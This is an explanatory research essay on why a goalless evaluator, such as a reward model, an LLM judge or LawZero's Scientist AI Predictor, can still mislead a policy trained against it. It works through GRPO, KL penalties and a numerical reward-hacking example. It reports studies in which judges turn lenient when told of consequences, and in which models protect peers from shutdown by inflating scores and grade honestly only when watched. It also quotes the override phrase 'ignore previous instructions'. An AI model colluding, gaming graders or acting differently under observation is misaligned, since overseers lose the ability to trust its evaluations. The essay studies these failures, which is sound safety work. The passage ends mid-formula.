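# Why an evaluator without goals still needs aligning when a policy is optimized against it

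## Background: training by evaluator and the regress objection

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It can then continue a page convincingly, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers shape how it responds. In much of this phase, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is very often another model. Developers use this method for alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, and critics object that the grading model then needs aligning too.

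The policy is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An evaluator is any system that scores or accepts the policy's outputs, such as a person with a rating form or a neural network that outputs a single number.

### One training step

A policy given the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Answer for a ten-year-old." can answer in many ways, because it writes in small units of text called tokens and draws each one from a probability distribution. Four attempts might give four different answers, which an evaluator might score 3, 5, 5 and 7. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the 7-point answer becomes a little more probable and the 3-point answer a little less. This cycle repeats many thousands of times with new prompts.

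The update doesn't depend on why an answer scored 7. It makes clear explanations more likely if the answer scored well for its clarity, but it makes long answers more likely if the answer was merely long and the evaluator overrates length.

A widely used way of turning scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. Its central quantity is the advantage of each answer:

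advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The four scores above have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, but the method limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a great deal of memory and computation.

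Subtracting the mean affects which evaluator errors can do damage. An evaluator that adds ten points to every answer's score does no harm, because the mean also rises by ten. If it adds ten points only to the worst of the four answers, the scores become 13, 5, 5 and 7, with a mean of 7.5. The update then makes the worst answer more likely and the other three less likely, including the best one. If all four answers get the same score, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the scores don't change the policy.

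### Where the scores come from

A short program can grade some tasks by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or by running code against a set of tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on training language models with a judge, lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and "most of alignment" as areas with no exact checker. The proofs in question are those in ordinary prose, since a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. For open-ended answers, no answer key lists the correct ways to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, or the correct tone for a reply to a grieving customer.

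People can grade such answers, and grading is usually easier than writing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likens the move from human demonstration to human rating to the distinction in complexity theory between problems that are easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to verify. But human grading is slow and expensive. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question and drew on about 144,000 questions, so a single pass would produce more than nine million answers. Longer answers also take more time and money to grade. The Google DeepMind document gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages, which would take even expert lawyers a very long time to check.

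A reward model extends a limited amount of human judgment to answers that no person has rated. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method's three basic steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preference data and train a reward model on it, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. To produce the preference data, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with an added output for a single number, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score.

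The standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. Each time a person prefers B, training narrows the gap. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen. That is the purpose of having one, but its mistakes on those answers can go unnoticed.

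A judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade outputs. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common method in which the judge receives the question, the policy's answer and one written criterion, and outputs "True" or "False". Each criterion has a weight, which the answer earns if the verdict is "True"; otherwise it earns zero. Suppose the question is why the sky is blue, and the criterion "the answer says that air scatters blue light more than red" has a weight of 2. If the judge grades correctly, an answer that says this earns 2 points and an answer about reflections from the ocean earns 0. GRPO then uses these scores exactly as it would use a reward model's output.

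Language-model judges are convenient because a developer can change what they reward by rewriting a sentence, without collecting new human comparisons. A general-purpose language model also already contains a good deal of knowledge about the subjects it grades. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe the hope behind using such judges where no answer key exists, which is that the judge's knowledge might pass to the model being trained.

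Researchers use the terms "reward model" and "judge" loosely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies "LLM-judge" to both reward models and prompted judges, and Google DeepMind's document extends "judge" to systems that monitor a model after its release. There is some reason for this. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic metrics of text quality, including prompted judges, perform the same basic task of taking in text and scoring how good it is. Researchers were already training text generators on such metrics before reward models became popular. The early metrics counted the words that an output shared with a reference text, and models learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Reward models and judges are far better graders than word counts, but they play the same role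 in training.

In every version, the score stands in for something else. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training optimizes, from the gold reward, the standard that score is meant to represent. For the blue-sky prompt, the proxy reward is the evaluator's score. The gold reward is how good the explanation is for a ten-year-old, or at least how good a careful human grader would judge it to be.

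### Selection and distance

An evaluator can steer outputs without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. With the four answers above, n is 4 and the user sees the 7-point answer. The policy's weights don't change, but the answers users see differ systematically from what the policy would give on a single attempt. Best-of-n and RL both apply optimization pressure, meaning that they select outputs for high scores, and the amount of pressure can vary in both.

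Researchers often measure optimization pressure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. If the policy has not changed, the divergence is zero. If a policy has only two answers to a prompt, gives each half the time before training, and gives the first 90 percent of the time afterward, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

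For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate how far selection moves the outputs with an exact formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Each possible answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of answers that the evaluator scores lower. One random answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n lands near the top more often, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the formula. The result is about 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 5.9 for best-of-1,000, and 10 for best-of-60,000. The formula doesn't depend on the evaluator's quality so, leaving tied scores aside, an excellent evaluator and an arbitrary one move the outputs equally far, but towards different answers.

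That is also the main weakness of KL divergence as a measure. It shows how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, and Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Training recipes still commonly subtract a KL penalty, either from the reward or, as in GRPO, from the objective that the algorithm maximizes. They do this because of overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

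### The objection and the reply

The regress objection is that a developer who uses a judge to align a policy can trust the result only if the judge is aligned. Checking the judge requires another evaluator, whose own alignment is also in doubt. Each new evaluator needs the same check, so the chain never ends and the problem is never solved.

A comment under *a proposal for ai alignment using directly opposing models*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes almost this argument. The post proposed that two models with opposite incentives should dispute whether a third had behaved well, with a judge to settle their disagreements. The commenter replied that the third model is aligned only if the judge is, and the judge only if a second judge is, and so on. The commenter also made an objection that doesn't depend on this infinite chain, which is that a developer who knew how to align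 the judge could apply the same method to the third model and leave the judge out. The proposer answered that the judge would be human except in the earliest part of training. That ends the chain with a person, but it requires the human labour that automated judges are supposed to save.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, formalizes the regress as a tower of AI systems in which each verifies the one below. However tall the tower is, nothing verifies the system at the top. The theorem assumes that every supervisor is a fully general system that rewrites itself as it runs. A judge whose weights stay frozen during training is much simpler, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

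Google DeepMind's document also says that a judge may be misaligned. It describes the danger as limited, since a judge only evaluates outputs and has few ways to act on the world, but it singles out collusion, in which a misaligned judge chooses not to flag a policy's bad behaviour. One proposed remedy is to have the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judge the next.

A judge can collude only if it has some purpose of its own, and the usual reply to the regress objection is that a judge doesn't need one. It takes in a text and returns a verdict, without choosing that verdict to bring about some later result. On this view, the judge has no goals that could be wrong, so a second judge would have nothing to align.

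LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build such an evaluator. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the system, which estimates probabilities and is meant to be "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". One intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents that people do not fully trust.

An evaluator without goals could still be mistaken, and mistaken in the same direction whenever it scored the same kind of answer. Would those errors alone make a policy trained on its scores go wrong? If so, how much of the regress objection still holds when the evaluator has no goals?

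## What it means for an evaluator to have no goals

A system has a goal, as the term is used here, if it selects its outputs for the effects they will have. A goalless evaluator doesn't choose its verdicts this way, though they may still have large effects. A thermometer reading of 40 degrees can send a child to hospital, but the thermometer doesn't show 40 degrees in order to send the child there.

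Many things produce useful results without aiming at them, so the definition needs a test. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent by this test, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is one, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

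In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left was going right to get the cheese, while one that keeps going right probably just had a habit. The test works only if the mouse can learn of the change.

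A related test separates aims from side effects. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so the money was his aim. He would still light it if something else were going to destroy the car, so the car's destruction was a side effect. The same test applies to a judge whose low scores cause a model to be retrained. If the judge would give the same scores even if the retraining were certain to happen anyway, the retraining is a side effect.

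Some researchers doubt that any such test can be objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that any system with outputs can be described as if it were pursuing something, and that a reward function worth zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. The counterfactual test avoids part of this problem, because an experimenter can often check whether an output changes when its effects change. But someone still has to decide which changes to try and where the system ends. Although a few trials can reveal a goal, no number of trials can prove that a system has none.

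### Five systems under the test

A thermostat has no goal by Kenton and colleagues' test, even though it appears to want a warm room when it turns the heater on in a cold one. They imagine rewiring the heater so that it cools. The thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its designers does count as an agent.

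A spam filter reads an email and returns a probability that it is spam. If the mail provider starts deleting flagged messages instead of moving them to a folder, a false alarm does far more harm, but the filter doesn't change the probabilities it returns.

Fornasiere and colleagues use a slightly different definition, in which a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that only learns to assign high probability to the correct label has no goal, but one that puts double weight on one class has a preference. If a message has a 40 percent chance of being spam, doubling the weight on spam raises the filter's output to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent, which is enough to flag the message at a threshold of one half. By the counterfactual test even this filter has no goal, since it would keep favoring the spam label after the provider began deleting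 messages. The preference belongs to the engineer who decided that missed spam was twice as bad as a false alarm, but it still affects which messages the filter flags.

A reward model with frozen weights resembles the spam filter. It gives an answer the same score whether that score is logged for research or used to train a product with millions of users. But the process that produced the reward model may have selected it for its effects. For example, a company might train ten reward models and keep the one whose policy retains the most users. None of the ten would adapt if its effects changed, but if flattery retains users, the one the company kept may well overrate flattery.

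A prompted language-model judge is harder to classify. Its weights are frozen too, but its prompt can describe the consequences of its verdict. Unlike a thermostat, it can therefore adapt to new consequences without retraining. Whether a given judge does so has to be tested.

A human rater has goals. For example, a rater who learns that a colleague will lose her job if the scores are low may raise them. Employers use human raters anyway, because most people also want to do the work properly and employers can check a sample of it.

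### Two senses of aligning an evaluator

"Aligning the judge" can mean giving the evaluator the right goals or making its scores accurate on the outputs that optimization will reach.

An evaluator can have good motives and still be inaccurate. A conscientious lawyer reviewing a very long contract wants to catch every bad clause but will probably miss some. A rater who cares only about being paid can still grade accurately if the employer compares enough of the grades with an expert's, and a program that checks a number against an answer key is accurate without having any motives.

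The most important case for the regress objection is an evaluator that has no relevant motive but gives inaccurate scores. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether agents that operate a computer had finished their tasks. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and for the strongest judges the ratio was still about two to one. The verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots, so judges tended to accept a failed run that ended with a claim of success. A judge can make this mistake without wanting the agent to succeed, simply by giving the agent's account too much weight.

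An evaluator's error profile describes which outputs it scores wrongly, in which direction and by how much, and an evaluator without goals has one too.

Accuracy also requires a standard. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how judges weigh the qualities of an answer, notes that better perception does not settle whose standards a judge should follow. Two judges may agree that one reply to a grieving customer is warmer and the other explains the refund more clearly, and still disagree about which is better. Someone has to decide how much weight to give warmth and clarity. An evaluator without goals therefore still applies somebody's values through the standard its builders gave it.

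An evaluator with no goals has no motives to worry about, but it can still be inaccurate, and a policy trained against it can exploit errors that nobody intended.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

The most developed design for a goalless evaluator is the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed it as a system that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives a formal argument for the Predictor.

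The answer that training aims at is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that remains after updating an initial belief on evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior over possible causal models of the world, which favours models with short descriptions. The prior and the data determine the posterior, and what anyone later does with the answer doesn't enter the formula. The authors call an answer honest if it follows this posterior, so an honest answer can still be wrong when the data are thin or the prior is bad.

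No computer can calculate such a posterior exactly. The Predictor, denoted Q, is a neural network that approximates it. Its training loss reaches zero only when its answer to every query matches the posterior.

#### Claims as records of speech

People say things for reasons, and a model that learns to continue human text can pick up those reasons along with the facts. The Scientist AI design therefore rewrites its data before training. Direct measurements, results of executed code and proven statements stay as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim, with the source, place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward enters the dataset only as something the society said.

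Suppose a drug initially has a 50 percent chance of working, and its maker has a 90 percent chance of announcing that it works if it does and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't. After the announcement, the probability that the drug works is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent. A system that treated the announcement as a fact would put it at 100 percent.

During training, whenever a record shows that someone claimed x, the Predictor must also consider the truth of x as one possible explanation of the record. This is how it learns to estimate the truth of claims that no one has measured directly. A user can then ask whether x is true, separately from whether people say it is.

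It is not yet known whether this works outside fields with plenty of direct measurements. The paper assumes that it will, because a fact explains many separate records at once, and suggests testing the assumption with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. It lists requirements for the rewriting but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

#### Training that ignores consequences

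An accurate predictor might still learn to influence the outcomes it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

The design deals with this through consequence-invariant training, in which the loss, the rule for updating the weights, and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on what would happen if someone used the Predictor's answers. A company that kept whichever reward model led to the best user retention would break this rule. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also add later observations to the data for a new training run, but they may not reward the current Predictor for causing those observations.

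The paper also gives a mathematical version. If a reshuffling of future events leaves both the past and the prior unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled version the same way. The paper proves that every such reshuffling also leaves the posterior unchanged.

One of their examples is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecast. Positive and negative numbers are mirror images in this world. A Predictor that respects the symmetry can't pull the number toward +5 from both sides, because any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5. It could still pull the number toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, and their paper says that the requirement is hard to test from a Predictor's behaviour.

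The Predictor is also an awkward case for the counterfactual test. Suppose it forecasts a share price and takes into account how traders will react to the forecast. If traders reacted differently, the forecast would change, so its output does depend on its effects. Under LawZero's minimal definition, a system "cares" about consequences if they influence its outputs in any way, so the forecast might count as caring. The design allows the forecast to change because the question is about effects, and excludes only changes that occur because the Predictor favours one effect over another.

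The difference matters most when two forecasts would each come true if published. The Predictor then can't choose between them based on accuracy. In this design, ordinary program code outside the Predictor makes the choice, and it must follow written criteria that people can audit.

### From predictions to a guardrail

The same outer code, called the Scaffold, controls the release of answers. Its designers first specify a harmful event, H. Before each release, the Scaffold gets two probabilities of H from the Predictor, one if the answer is released and one if nothing is. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if release increases the predicted log-odds by at least a chosen threshold.

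In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, then a 30 percent chance that releasing the 55 percent figure leads to serious harm. If the chance of harm without the release were 1 percent, the release would raise the log-odds of harm from about −4.6 to −0.85. That increase of 3.75 would exceed any sensible threshold, so the user doesn't get the figure.

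The guardrail can check an AI agent's proposed action in the same way. It is an evaluator because it accepts or rejects another system's outputs. But it rejects an output because of what releasing it would do, so the guardrail as a whole does act for the sake of an effect. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but claim that the Predictor has no goal and that the goal of avoiding H is in a short rule that auditors can read.

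### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A guardrail is only as good as the probabilities it receives. The safety argument asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing at all. The main theorem says that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

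Both terms rely on sorting Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Before training, the network's weights are random, and a small share of the possible networks in each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest such share in any band. Training then makes some networks more likely than others, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

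The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times its starting value, and the starting value is at most R_shell, so the share is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit. The theorem therefore adds little to its assumptions, and the argument depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to miss it each time. With 100 users and 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all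 of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure is so small because it treats the mistakes as independent. Suppose instead that a single misconception, such as that agreeing with a distressed user is always supportive, caused all 10,000 mistakes. The dangerous share would then be roughly the share of Predictors with that misconception, which might be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in an appendix, noting that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the training loss. The judges in *OSReward* are ordinary language models, not Predictors, but their errors were far from independent, with the same dominant mistake appearing in every model family.

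According to the paper, C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favours dangerous networks. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it does respond to. Nobody can currently compute C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

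A simpler fallback is that, with enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and its guardrail should then be as safe as one that used the posterior itself. This version needs no assumption about C_bad, but it does assume that the posterior's own guardrail is safe.

### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers only misalignment that arises inside the Predictor, not uncoordinated errors caused by a lack of data or computing power. Their definition of danger uses the posterior's estimate of harm, so a Predictor that fails to predict a hazard may not count as dangerous if the data contained no evidence of it.

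Adversarial queries, which are inputs designed to get a wrong answer, are also out of scope. According to the paper, the system should have some resistance to one familiar attack, because it would record "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote, not as an order. The paper leaves a full defence to future work.

The third exclusion is agentic scaffolds. The outer code may call an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check it. The combined system may then pursue goals even though the Predictor has none, so the system's safety needs a separate argument.

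These exclusions are reasonable for a paper about hidden goals, but they leave out much of what an evaluator would face in a training loop, where a policy's outputs can drift toward whatever the evaluator wrongly accepts.

Choosing H is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues write that specifying harm in a way that withstands optimization pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that H needn't be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the Predictor's training. That is a fair answer for a guardrail that screens occasional requests, but a weaker one if a developer trains a policy on the guardrail's verdicts, because the training would put the definition of H under optimization pressure.

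### Judges made from assistant models

Today's judges are mostly general-purpose assistants with a grading prompt, and these assistants have usually been through both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a language model that only predicts text isn't goal-directed, but that either kind of training can easily make it so.

The clearest sign that a judge has a goal would be a change in its verdict when it is told what the verdict will cause. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models for this. The models marked 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, with either a neutral prompt or one that added a statement about consequences. The added statement was that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead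 to its release to millions of users.

The judges often became more lenient. A version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest shift highlighted in the paper. It marked 33.1 percent of borderline harmful responses from the HarmBench benchmark as unsafe with the neutral prompt, and 23.3 percent when high scores would lead to release. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments.

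The details of this behavior don't fit a goal well, even though it looks like one. If the goal were to protect the public, the judges should have become stricter when release was at stake. If it were to protect the evaluated model, they should have shifted most when the threat was permanent shutdown, but on the borderline HarmBench responses all three judges shifted less for shutdown than for retraining. On a second benchmark, WildGuard, the same DeepSeek judge became slightly stricter on borderline responses when release was at stake, marking 37.2 percent unsafe instead of 34.9. Gupta and colleagues suspect that models learn in training to be more agreeable when told the stakes are high, a habit that would distort scores even without a goal behind it.

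Stronger evidence of goals comes from models that work as agents. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it evaluated, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some inflated the scores of underperforming peers to keep them above a shutdown threshold, and some graded accurately only when they thought people were watching. The models that inflated scores were choosing verdicts for their effect. But they knew about the peer and the threshold, and a judge that sees only a question and an answer has much less information to act on.

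Researchers have also found that judges favour their own writing, a bias called self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the authors' names removed only about eight percent of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges followed written criteria, and it was stronger when a judge recognized the text as its own. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in an experiment that removed stylistic cues and controlled for quality and each judge's harshness. Telling judges that a choice was their own or another model's still biased them.

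A judge can show self-preference, overrating text in its own style, without aiming at any outcome, just as a spam filter can overrate certain words. A policy that learns to write in the judge's style gets the same reward whether or not the judge has a goal.

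## The argument, premise by premise

The case of the judge that overrates its own style is one instance of a more general argument:

1. The evaluator scores some outputs wrongly.
2. Some of these errors put bad outputs above good ones.
3. The policy can produce those bad outputs.
4. Optimization moves probability toward whatever scores highest.
5. Errors that are rare at the start can therefore dominate the result.

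The first four lines are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. None of them refers to a goal in the evaluator. Suppose a developer ran a frozen judge on every possible answer to a prompt, wrote the scores in a table and deleted the judge. Training on the table would produce the same policy as training on the judge. A table can't have goals, so anything that went wrong in that training run would have to come from the scores.

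### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy answers maths questions, and 60 percent of its answers are correct. Another 39.9 percent are wrong in ordinary ways, and the last 0.1 percent share a flawed pattern, such as a confident proof that assumes its conclusion. The judge accepts 95 percent of the correct answers, 10 percent of the ordinary wrong ones and 99 percent of those with the flawed pattern. Its verdict is therefore right for about 93 percent of the answers (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.399 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 0.01).

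Suppose that training maximizes the average acceptance rate minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The solution is what *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilting of the starting policy:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(acceptance rate ÷ β)

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one kind of answer to another can't improve the total. So "acceptance rate − β × ln(new ÷ old)" must be equal for every kind, and solving for the new probability gives the formula. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so increases the optimization pressure.

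| β | KL divergence (nats) | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Flawed pattern | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 91.7% | 0% | 8.3% | 0.953 |
| 0.00625 | 3.0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.970 |
| Approaching 0 | 6.9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.990 |

At β = 0.1 the judge works very well. The ratio of correct answers to ordinary wrong ones grows by a factor of e^8.5, or about 4,900, while the ratio of flawed-pattern answers to correct ones grows by a factor of only 1.5. At β = 0.00625 the gap between 0.95 and 0.99 raises that second ratio by a factor of about 600, which cancels the initial 600-to-1 lead of correct answers. The average acceptance rate rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the judge's scores would see steady improvement.

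Making the flawed pattern rarer at the start doesn't help much. If it began at 0.01 percent of answers instead of 0.1 percent, it would still reach half of them at about 4.2 nats instead of 3. Best-of-n has the same weakness. If the acceptance rates serve as scores, it selects the flawed pattern whenever the pattern appears among the n answers, and at a starting rate of 0.1 percent, 693 answers give an even chance of that.

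### Evaluators that seem not to err

A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean is a counterexample to the first premise when the only question is whether a formal proof is valid, so the argument doesn't apply there. But developers often want more than an automatic checker verifies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer. Rewards for code depend on unit tests, which never cover everything the code might do.

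In 1991 the economists Holmström and Milgrom studied a similar problem in employment contracts. They proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI. It concludes that reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores through behaviour its developers don't want, is inevitable when the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. The amount of harm depends on how much the measured qualities trade off against the unmeasured ones. If clearer writing always came with greater accuracy, for example, a judge could safely grade clarity alone.

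Developers could also try to remove the errors as they find them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) agree that a designer can usually patch any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. The bound is large because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must identify many. If any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs something like a million safe alternatives.

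The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real evaluators generalize, and a judge that can spot one circular proof will probably spot many. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version with perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between them. The theorems therefore support the claim that some errors will remain more strongly than the claim that many will.

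### Errors that are only noise

If an evaluator's errors were random, they might do little harm. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. They prove that if X is independent of V, both have light tails and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true value as far as one likes. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme values are very rare. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, with mean zero and the same spread. An answer that scores 4 then has a true value of 2 on average. Since half of the apparent gain is real, selecting harder still helps.

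The result changes if the errors have heavy tails. Suppose that one in 100 million of the original policy's answers gets an error of +10,000. A new policy that gives such answers once in 10,000 tries raises the average reward by about 1, while its KL divergence from the original is less than 0.001 nats. The KL penalty barely changes, and the answers needn't be any better than before. Kwa and colleagues checked a reward model called Starling 7B on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model and found that its scores looked roughly normal, so this danger didn't seem to be present.

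Independence is the harder assumption to defend, and Kwa and colleagues write that it seems to fail in practice. In the worked example, all scores lie between 0 and 1, so heavy tails are impossible. The policy still goes wrong because the judge's error depends on the kind of answer. The judge underrates correct answers by 0.05 and overrates the flawed pattern by 0.99. The judges in *OSReward* also made systematic errors, tending to accept failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

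Some evaluator errors even help training. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers when these are more common than excellent ones, so an evaluator that wrongly gives mediocre answers a low score can speed up learning. A judge that gives no credit for half-finished proofs is inaccurate, but it may train a better prover than one that gives fair partial credit. The second premise still holds, because it requires only that some errors favour bad outputs. Helpful errors elsewhere don't cancel these, since optimization selects the highest-scoring answers rather than averaging over all of them.

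### Errors that the policy cannot reach

An evaluator's error does no damage if the policy never produces the output that the evaluator misjudges. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for token strings that Starling would overrate. The best string they found was so improbable that a policy using it for 1 percent of its answers would have moved more than 13 nats from its starting point, and its average reward would have risen by only a few hundredths of a point.

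Sampling also limits what training can find. The roughly nine million answers in the *DeepSeekMath* example would include the 0.1 percent pattern about 9,000 times, but would probably never include a one-in-a-billion pattern.

Shang and colleagues prove a stronger version that doesn't depend on sampling. In a simplified model of training with a single prompt, they show that errors confined to sufficiently improbable answers leave the final policy almost unchanged, even if the algorithm can compute its updates exactly. But "sufficiently improbable" depends on how long training lasts. The permitted starting probability is

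2ε ÷ (Δ × exp(10B²T))

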